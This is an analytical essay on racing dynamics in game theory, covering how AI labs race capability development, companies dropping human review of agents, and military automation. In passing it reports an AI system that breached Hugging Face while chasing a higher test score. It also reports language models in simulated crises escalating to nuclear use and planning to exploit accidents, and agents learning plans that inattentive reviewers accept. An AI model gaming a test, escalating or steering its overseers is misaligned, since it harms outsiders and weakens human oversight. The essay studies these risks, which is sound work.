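(T − R + P − S)τ.

In the hardest version, where mutual cooperation earned 10 points over the minute, this is 0.16 points if responding takes 1% of the game. With eight moves it is 2 points, which is enough to make defecting first worthwhile.

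### When a fast reply hurts

The students could see exactly what their partner was doing. When evidence is noisy, a player who replies sooner also has less evidence to go on. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separate three changes that are equivalent when monitoring is perfect: greater patience, shorter rounds and faster reports. With imperfect monitoring, greater patience still helps, but shorter rounds and faster reports can make cooperation harder.

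Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that two firms can't sustain a cartel at all, even with payments between them, if three conditions hold. News about the market arrives as a continuous, noisy stream without sudden events, the firms can respond to it quickly, and it reflects only their total output, so it doesn't reveal who overproduced.

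The illustrative game shows why. Suppose both sides watch a noisy measure of their combined haste, such as the volume of changes reaching a shared platform. Over a month, one side's cheating raises the measure by one standard deviation, the size of a typical random fluctuation. The monthly discount factor is 0.9. If the reading for a round exceeds a limit, both sides race forever, so they set the highest limit that still deters cheating. Only the length of a round varies, and neither side can change its speed during a round.

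| Length of a round | Value of restraint | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | restraint fails | – |
| 1 month | 0.49 | 41 years |
| 1 day | 0.37 | 20 months |
| 12 hours | 0.30 | 10 months |
| 1 hour | restraint fails | – |

Restraint fails with 18-month rounds because a cheat gains for too long before anyone can respond, and it fails with one-hour rounds because an hour of data gives almost no evidence of whether anyone cheated. The effect of cheating on the measure grows in proportion to time, while random fluctuations grow with its square root. A month of cheating therefore shifts the monthly reading by one standard deviation, a day shifts the daily reading by 0.18, and an hour shifts the hourly reading by 0.04. With monthly rounds, a reading above the limit is 15 times as likely if somebody has cheated. With daily rounds it is 1.8 times as likely, so the sides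 must accept far more false alarms to get the same deterrence.

Sides that judge each other only on the monthly total can sustain restraint only if they commit to a speed for the month or don't see the readings until it ends. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why this monthly judgement fails if the sides can act every day and see the readings as they come in. If the readings have been low for two weeks, each side can cheat with little fear of reaching the limit, and if they have been high, each leaves it to the other to bring the total down.

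Fast replies shorten the time in which a cheat profits, but they also mean that each reply rests on less evidence. Only the first effect was present in Friedman and Oprea's laboratory, where players could tell for certain from the screen whether someone had cheated. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo added noise to prices in a laboratory market and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. With this noise, the ability to respond quickly no longer helped players collude.

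The harm also depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose inspectors find an unreviewed action in 5% of months when both sides are honest and in 20% of months when one is cheating. A discovery is about four times as likely under cheating however finely the sides divide the month, so with the lightest punishment that deters cheating, the loss from false alarms is only about 0.03 at any speed. A clean audit is the opposite kind of evidence, a good sign that appears less often when someone cheats. Fast replies make it useless, because most hours pass without a clean audit whether or not anyone cheats. Similarly, in Pearce and colleagues' model, limited cooperation survives frequent moves when the signals are bad news, but none survives when they are good news.

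### Automated retaliation

Software can respond to a rival's haste within a second, which would deter cheating very well if it could detect that haste as reliably as the students could see each other's choices. It usually won't be able to, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a person reviewed an action. A program that checks a rival every second and is wrong once in a million checks would retaliate against an honest rival about every 12 days. If the rival runs its own strict tit-for-tat program, the two could exchange thousands of retaliations before anyone explained the first mistake.

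Waiting before deciding whether to retaliate gives evidence time to accumulate. In the example above, moving from daily to monthly rounds raises the value of restraint from 0.37 to 0.49, but a cheat then profits for up to a month. The sides can still record everything continuously, as long as neither sees or acts on the record too early.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe a similar arrangement in an illegal cartel of companies that made lysine, an amino acid. The companies first agreed on a target price, but when prices fell, executives blamed one another and the agreement failed. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures averaged out some of the noise and showed who had cheated. Because the penalty was a purchase rather than a price war, a mistake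 would mostly have moved money between members instead of costing all of them.

Two AI companies could copy the legal part of this design. Each month, an outside evaluator might report what share of each company's agent actions went unreviewed, and a company over the agreed limit could compensate the other or accept extra review the next month. The companies would first need to make sure that the agreement didn't break competition law. It would be useless if a company could win the contest by cheating for a month.

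## Which game AI firms are playing

AI companies are in two races. They compete to build stronger models, and they and their customers compete to get more work out of AI agents, which is easier if nobody stops to check what the agents do. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to slow the first race. Whether they can do so depends on why they are racing.

### Why three laboratories race

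In Gan's model of competing laboratories, the race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to use for research on stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

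Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but dangerous models also run for more months. With the numbers Gan chose, the benefit is larger. Suppose the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole race) falls by V when all three laboratories arrive a month later. If only one of them delays, the hazard falls by V/3, because each laboratory creates a third of the danger. That laboratory also loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%. A common rule delays everyone equally and leaves the odds unchanged, so the laboratories would jointly accept any month's delay with a V above 0.25%.

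Gan also removes each cause of the race separately. The table gives the results, including a figure of 37 months calculated from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| | V needed to accept another month | Computing power for research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
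| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A laboratory with a research share of 0.06% is still doing research. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69 that share is more than all the computing power the laboratory had at the start.

How much of the gap between the race and the common rule the prize explains depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize is made independent of speed first, that closes 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91%. If the laboratories first count all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and making the prize independent of speed then closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger needs three times as much safety in return for anything it gives up. Averaged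 over the two orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap.

These percentages are less informative than they look because they depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the pull of the prize so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The prize therefore accounts for whatever impatience and neglected risk don't. If the race carries a 25% risk instead, the prize's average share falls to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and neglected risk alone would push the laboratories beyond the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5 to 10%, although those aren't estimates for a race at full speed.

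### A prisoner's dilemma on these numbers

Gan's formulas also give the payoffs needed to identify the game. As in the main example, a surviving laboratory is worth 1 without the prize and 4 with it. A laboratory's payoff is its expected value, multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe and discounted for the wait. The table compares the common pace with the full race.

| Payoff to one laboratory | Other two keep the common pace | Other two race |
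|---|---|---|
| Common pace | R = 1.59 | S = 0.34 |
| Race | T = 2.24 | P = 0.48 |

Racing raises a laboratory's payoff by about 41% whatever the others do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It remains one if the race carries a 25% risk, but racing then raises the payoff by only about 9%.

Trust alone can't end such a race. A penalty for speed could, but with the payoffs in the table it would have to exceed 0.65, about 41% of what a laboratory gets under the common rule. Alternatively, the other laboratories would need at least a 37% chance of discovering a cheater early enough to leave the cheater no better off than in a full race.

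If one laboratory adopts the common pace alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. By the same formulas, the laboratory ends up about a fifth worse off than in the full race, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. But when one of three level laboratories slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving laboratory is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

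### Why sharing findings slows the race

Gan finds one arrangement that slows the three laboratories without imposing a speed limit. If each publishes its findings about capability immediately, all three are always equally advanced, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize.

Sharing also stops laboratories from neglecting shared risk. When three laboratories work separately, one that does more research gets the full benefit of an earlier arrival date, but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by doing the same. When they share everything, its extra research has a third of the effect that all three would have on both the date and the danger. Each laboratory therefore weighs speed against danger as the whole industry would, and total research falls to the level under the common rule.

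Publication would achieve less in practice than in the model. If findings come out after a delay, the laboratory that made them keeps a head start during the delay, and any research it keeps private restores part of the contest. Foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model also includes only the risk of AI escaping control, so it leaves out the risk that criminals or terrorists might use what the laboratories publish.

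### More competitors, more resources

Adding laboratories makes the race worse in Gan's main example. Two racing laboratories use 11% of their computing power for research and face a 53% risk. Four use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety, and more of the pool goes to speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's "suicide region"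 rests on the same reasoning, but here the number of competitors determines whether firms enter it.

The critical number also matters for proposals to restrict computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe more likely in a crowded industry, but less likely when there are few firms. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has reason to spend some of the extra resources on reaching it safely. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but raise it in an industry with few firms.

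Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm slowing down first. They find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. They also see a case for a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to take more care.

### What the companies did in 2026

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The statement may have increased trust a little by showing that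 people inside rival companies shared a worry. The signers also asked for better monitoring, but the statement itself neither provided it nor changed the payoffs.

An accident may have changed how OpenAI saw its payoffs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No agreement required OpenAI to pause its own training, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced it to.

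In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, soon backed him (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Their support is weak evidence that either would slow down, because every company would like its rivals to do so. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). That promise is stronger evidence, because keeping it would let outsiders see what the company is doing.

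Both companies have since let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This is a real change in monitoring, and because METR works inside both companies, each has some reason to believe METR's reports about the other. But the companies haven't agreed on a pace for METR to check.

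Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each committed to internal safety controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an oversight committee of independent board members. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later. The Accord improves monitoring of safety work, and regular meetings between the companies may build trust. But it doesn't require them to publish audit results, so a company may learn little about its rivals.

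The Accord also has no penalties or speed limit, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. It could still reduce the danger. If audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the added safety by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. The same safety effort under a common rule would cut the risk to 4.1%.

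A law could change the payoffs directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for one. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include risk assessments, audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. A speed limit with penalties would make racing less attractive even to a company that didn't trust its rivals.

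### The antitrust suit and the protection of incumbents

Competition law may make an agreement between the companies harder. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

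If the companies agree to mutual restraint, the threat of damages lowers R, their payoff from it. The threat also discourages talk that might build trust, since the plaintiffs use such talk as evidence. A company that slows down on its own faces less risk, because the relevant part of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements.

Critics of the proposals reasonably worry that joint slowing would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it, and objects to the industry policing itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, which opposed Amodei's earlier proposals, argued that expensive safety rules could keep out smaller competitors,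 as an onerous approval process would keep out makers of generic drugs.

Gan's model gives these critics some support. The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, as a cartel would. It reduces the danger only because a catastrophe would destroy the laboratories' own profits, and it gives no weight to customers who wait longer for better models. The leader also keeps its lead if every laboratory slows equally, whereas sharing all findings would slow the race just as much but remove that lead.

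A company can also support a common rule for selfish reasons without being dishonest about the danger. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may want rules for the whole industry because they are tired of sacrificing safety to keep up. Asking whom a rule would slow down is therefore more useful than asking why a company supports it. A cap on research at the largest laboratories would slow the leader considerably, whereas an expensive licence for every new model might mostly hurt its smaller rivals.

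### When a supplier profits from speed

Whether a company reviews its agents' actions may depend partly on what its supplier finds profitable to sell. Stock exchanges show how a supplier can keep its customers racing.

An exchange could end the trading race by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and processing them together, which would make a lead of a few microseconds worthless. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) ask why the large exchanges haven't done this. They estimate that US exchanges earn only about $0.0001 per share from each side of a trade. The exchanges earn several times more by selling speed (faster data and space for traders' computers next to their own), which brought in an estimated $675 to $790 million in 2015.

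If one exchange switched to batches, investors would save money by trading there, and it could charge them for the improvement. But rivals could copy the design, and competition would then push trading fees back down. The exchanges could also no longer sell speed. They therefore face their own prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping the fast design. Budish and colleagues show that repeated play can sustain this cooperation, so the threat of retaliation, which could restrain racers, keeps the race going here.

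Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exchange earns 10 a year from selling speed. An exchange that switched alone would earn 40 a year until the others copied it, and nothing after that. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, switching is profitable only if the others take at least three years to copy it. A regulator could therefore get the first exchange to switch by giving it a period of exclusive use, without forcing the others to follow. Budish and colleagues think a modest push like this might be enough.

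Like an exchange, a supplier of AI agents that charges by use benefits from speed, because agents that never wait for approval do more work. But the comparison is loose, because a software company can often switch to a different agent, whereas speed bought from one exchange is useless on another, so each exchange can charge a lot for it. A supplier also suffers if its agent destroys a customer's data, so it has a reason to sell checks on the agent's actions as well as speed.

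### Do rivals make companies stop checking?

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that people who use AI face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to check its work. Everyone benefits when others check, because they can then rely on what others produce, but each person saves effort by not checking. Once most people stop checking, a careful user produces less than everyone else and comes under pressure to stop too, which Hila calls delegation lock-in. In small groups, Hila expects something closer to an assurance game, in which people who agree to disclose their use of AI and document their sources have no reason to break the agreement.

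Hila assumes these payoffs without testing them, and the argument is about individual users. The argument applies best to companies when one company's mistakes spread to others. If many companies build on shared code, each may rely on the others to check it.

A company with no rivals might also drop review, because it would value the extra output too. To show that competition is responsible, a study would have to find that companies relax their checks after a rival does, or that companies with close rivals check less than others whose agents are equally accurate. Anthropic's figures on auto mode include neither comparison. The evidence about development has a similar gap, because Gan assumed how fast the laboratories race, and executives who complain of competitive pressure would benefit if their rivals slowed down.

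Human review can also fail long before a company decides to abandon it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people gradually get worse at supervising an agent because they approve so many routine requests that they stop paying attention, and because they lose skills the agent now uses for them. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, simple plans that tired people accept. The paper reviews earlier research and doesn't measure rivalry between companies.

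If they are right, review loses its value even without pressure from a competitor. Anthropic's testers became less attentive over a session. In the illustrative game, with a 3% risk and a slow rival, a similar decline would lower the speed advantage needed to justify skipping review from about 0.05 to 0.015. If the advantage were 0.03, a company would do better to review at first and stop later, even though its agent and its rival had stayed the same.

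Mitchell and colleagues suggest shorter shifts, rotation between tasks and reviewing related actions in batches. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them. Planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones, but it measures attention directly. An outside evaluator could run the same test at two rival companies and tell each how many errors the other's reviewers caught, without revealing what either company was building.

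## Which game states are playing with fast military AI

An outside evaluator can work inside two rival AI companies, but two enemy armies are unlikely to let the same evaluator watch them both. A military mistake can also do far more harm than a deleted database, because it can start a war. Speed here means how fast a state acts, and each state has to decide whether its software may fire, or strike back at a computer network, before a person approves the action.

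### A crisis that starts with a sensor error

Suppose two states, A and B, have ships and drones facing each other across a disputed strait. Each has set its air defences either to wait for an officer's approval or to respond automatically. All the numbers are invented.

1. A's radar mistakes a weather balloon for a missile. Over a whole crisis, each side has a 4% chance of making a mistake like this. If A requires approval, an officer checks a second sensor and rejects the alarm.
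2. If A responds automatically, its battery fires within seconds and destroys one of B's patrol aircraft.
3. If B requires approval, its commander sees a single shot with no follow-up and has time to telephone A. One such incident in four still leads to war.
4. If B also responds automatically, it fires on A's battery. A's sensors now report an attack that is real, so A's system fires again. Three such incidents in four lead to war.

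Approval matters most for the first shot, because an officer would probably approve the later ones.

If one side is automatic, the chance of war is 4% × 25%, or 1%. If both are, either can make the first mistake, so the chance of a mistaken shot rises to 7.84% and the chance of war to 5.9%. In this example, war lowers each side's payoff by 100.

In the illustrative game, the speed advantage was a single number because speed only moved a prize from one side to the other. In a military crisis, the fast side's gain may differ from the slow side's loss. For example, a state that wants nothing from its neighbour gains little by shooting first but could lose its fleet if its neighbour shoots first. Let g be the expected gain of a side that uses automatic response against a rival that waits for approval, and d the rival's expected loss. Automatic response is the better reply to a waiting rival if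 g > 1, and to an automatic rival if d > 4.9.

The table measures payoffs from the outcome in which both sides require approval, which counts as zero.

| g | d | Automatic, rival waits (T) | Waits, rival automatic (S) | Both automatic (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −11 | −5.9 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 10 | −0.5 | −11 | −5.9 | assurance game |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −5.9 | chicken |
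| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −4 | −5.9 | approval dominant |

If g and d were equal, this crisis could never be an assurance game, because the second side to automate adds almost five times as much danger as the first. Anyone who thinks that two armed states would both keep human approval if they trusted each other therefore assumes that each state fears being struck much more than it hopes to gain by striking.

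Better sensors can make the crisis more dangerous. In the chicken row, one side probably automates and the other gives way, with a 1% chance of war. If the sensor error rate halves to 2%, automatic response becomes the better reply to an automatic rival once d exceeds 2.5. With d at 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides automate, and the chance of war rises to 3%.

### When automation buys time

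Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that autonomous systems can shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide. Pressure to fight at machine speed shortens it, and *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement, makes people less likely to use the time that remains. But automation can also process warnings and pass on orders faster, which leaves more time for the decision. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, and checking the warning and sending orders takes nine, leaders have six minutes to decide. If software cuts the nine minutes to three, they have 12.

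They argue that whether a state uses automation this way depends on its confidence in its *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that fears losing this ability will find risky forms of autonomy more attractive. The crisis table gives the same result. A state sure that it can retaliate loses less by waiting, so d falls. If d falls from 10 to 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken, and approval becomes the dominant strategy in the assurance game. A rival that expects retaliation also gains less by striking first, which lowers g.

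Horowitz and colleagues add that a state might try to coerce its rivals by automating its nuclear launch procedures or threatening to. Players in the game of chicken have the same incentive to appear reckless, but if both sides automate, each gets that game's worst payoff.

They wrote mainly about older systems that follow fixed rules, and thought cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in using machine learning for nuclear operations. A later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, keeps the argument about second strikes and applies it to newer AI. It adds that states afraid of losing a conventional war before they have time to think may plan to launch on warning, before an attack has landed, or authorize subordinates in advance to fire.

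The article also gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces test their systems rigorously because they want them to work. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed the warning on. The article concedes that evidence on AI in nuclear forces is still too scarce to settle the question, so the link between a secure second strike and caution remains a plausible theory.

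Developers are building tools that speed up human decisions as well as tools that replace them. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army research project that would let commanders simulate possible courses of action during a live operation. A tool like this shortens planning and leaves the choice to the commander, who could use the time saved to question an alarm or to attack sooner.

### How much speed matters in cyber conflict

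Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that AI changes the pace of cyber operations less than one might expect, even though computer networks seem a natural place for a race to act fastest. Many steps, such as scanning a network or downloading malicious software, are already so fast that AI can hardly speed them up, and attackers sometimes go slowly on purpose to avoid detection. AI could help more with slow technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing patches.

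Whole operations are slow because people and institutions have to agree on what they want. Lohn expects that some of this delay would remain even if states delegated the decisions to superhuman machines, because the machines would still have to find out what different officials wanted. If a cyber operation takes 40 days, removing a ten-minute human approval at the final step shortens it by less than 0.02%. Saving those ten minutes could still matter to a defender that has only minutes to stop an intrusion, so the speed advantage depends on which decision a state automates.

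Lohn also suggests that fear of a rival's delegation may spread delegation more than any improvement in AI does. If so, states are probably in an assurance game with the kind of reciprocal fear that Schelling described. In chicken or a prisoner's dilemma, expecting a rival to delegate wouldn't make a state more willing to delegate. But Lohn calls the study's assessments preliminary. They come from reviewing existing arguments and reasoning about how AI might change them, not from measuring why any state delegated a decision.

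### What AI models do in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on a scale that the models couldn't see. Using tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, scored 450. Nine games had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won.

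| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |

Of the three models, only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The other two models were aggressive with or without a deadline.

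Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. One told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another that defeat would end their nation's independence. Payne argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline as the cause, but the design can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

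In games with a deadline, the models also knew which turn would be the last but had no less time to think, so the experiment is closer to a test of known last rounds than of decision delay. The theory of repeated games would predict GPT-5.2's escalation as the end approached.

The simulation's accidents more closely resemble the crisis in the strait. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only that player knew. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that an accident escalated. A player could publicly admit an accident, but some models instead planned to exploit the impression of recklessness it created. None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

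Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of single decisions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised that share for three models. The study didn't vary deadlines.

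A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. A commander who asked the same question twice could therefore get different advice. The inconsistency also makes restraint harder to recognise, because a rival can't easily tell a change of policy from ordinary variation in the model's output.

Neither study shows what a real automated defence would do. Both used general-purpose language models, which newer ones have since replaced, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The results are more relevant to the advice those humans might receive.

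### Why human approval is hard to verify

Two states that promised to keep human approval would each want to verify that the other was complying. But the approval requirement can be a software setting. Satellite photos of a missile battery don't show whether it needs an officer's approval to fire, and the operator can change the setting in seconds once a crisis begins.

A state can learn little from a rival's behaviour about whether its weapons fire automatically until it's too late. If a system fires within a second of an alarm, nobody approved that particular shot, but after three minutes, an officer may have approved it or the software may have been set to delay. In the strait, a state that secretly switched to automatic response would fire by mistake in only 4% of crises, so its rival would learn nothing from the other 96% unless somebody attacked.

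This greatly weakens the threat of retaliation in later crises. If both sides used a grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma in the first row of the table, and each learned the other's setting after every crisis, restraint would need a discount factor of only 2/7.9, or about 0.25. If only a mistaken shot reveals the setting, the requirement rises to 0.89. That is high, because the discount factor includes the chance that the rivals will face each other in another crisis.

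**Logs** could lower the discount factor needed for mutual restraint. Each system might record every alarm, shot and approval in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, and an outside body could examine samples after a crisis. If these checks exposed an automatic setting after 30% of crises, a discount factor of 0.53 would be enough. Logs could also help show that a shot was an accident, which would reduce retaliation for mistakes. They can't show what setting a rival is using now or, as with coding agents, whether the person approving paid attention.

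**Inspections** of software have a similar weakness. In Lohn's analysis, a defender that captured an AI agent planted in its network might learn by questioning it whether the rival meant it for spying or sabotage. This would reassure the defender only if the rival couldn't easily update the agent, and Lohn assumes that updates will usually be trivial. An approval setting is at least as easy to change. Inspectors could learn more from hardware, such as a firing circuit that needs a physical key, if rebuilding it took weeks. States would still worry about exposing military secrets, the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control.

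**Geographic limits** restrict where systems are placed, which outsiders can see, so they do not depend on the hidden setting. Two states might keep all systems capable of automatic response at least 300 kilometres apart. A missile travelling one kilometre a second would then take five minutes to arrive, compared with 100 seconds from 100 kilometres away. The extra time lowers d, because a side that waits for approval is less likely to lose its forces before an officer can answer. Such limits suit ships and large missile batteries, but they would do little about small drones that can be hidden in a truck and nothing about cyber weapons.

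**Hotlines** can help a waiting commander who is looking for a reason not to retaliate, but they can't verify that an attack was an accident, since a deliberate attacker could make the same claim. Suppose a hotline cuts the chance that a mistake by one automatic side leads to war from 25% to 10%. In the chicken row, the risk of war falls from 1% to 0.4%. But the hotline also makes automation safer for the side that adopts it, so automating is now the better response to a waiting rival whenever g exceeds 0.4. In the assurance row, where g is 0.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to automate is only 0.1, which a small chance of exposure could outweigh, so a hotline works best alongside some check on automation. If both sides automate anyway, the exchange may end before anyone can use the hotline.

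*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. This would mainly help states recognise accidents. It wouldn't require proof that states were keeping human approval, which is probably why it looks achievable.

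Before states could verify a limit on autonomous weapons, they would also have to agree on what it covers. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the term "autonomous weapons" still has no agreed meaning. If one state counts a missile that picks its own target after launch as autonomous and another doesn't, each can accuse the other of cheating even if both keep their promises.

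### The UN decision and the new US command

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They didn't commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The convention that governs the talks has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

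The decision could help with definitions, and two years of talks may give states a better idea of which rivals would accept a limit. That matters in an assurance game. But the decision creates no inspections or penalties, so it doesn't help states in a prisoner's dilemma. Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, which would remove the veto. However, a treaty without the United States and Russia would restrain neither, and restraint by 100 other countries wouldn't make it safer for either to wait.

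The United States is reorganising its forces around drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, presenting it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The plan needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

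The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and adapt them in use. It mostly concerns how fast weapons are developed and bought, and doesn't cover whether a person must approve a strike. The command could still affect that choice. One officer can approve the shots of three drones more easily than those of 300, so larger fleets make human approval harder, which raises both g and d. Rivals may also take the command as a sign that the United States will automate, and in an assurance game that belief alone can lead them to automate first.

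Cheap drones could also lower the chance that a sensor error leads to war, because a government that loses an unmanned aircraft has less reason to fight than one that loses a crew. But that lower risk would also weaken one of the main reasons to wait for approval. The command might help most by setting one approval rule for all US drone forces and giving rivals a single office to call after an accident, but neither task is part of its stated mission.
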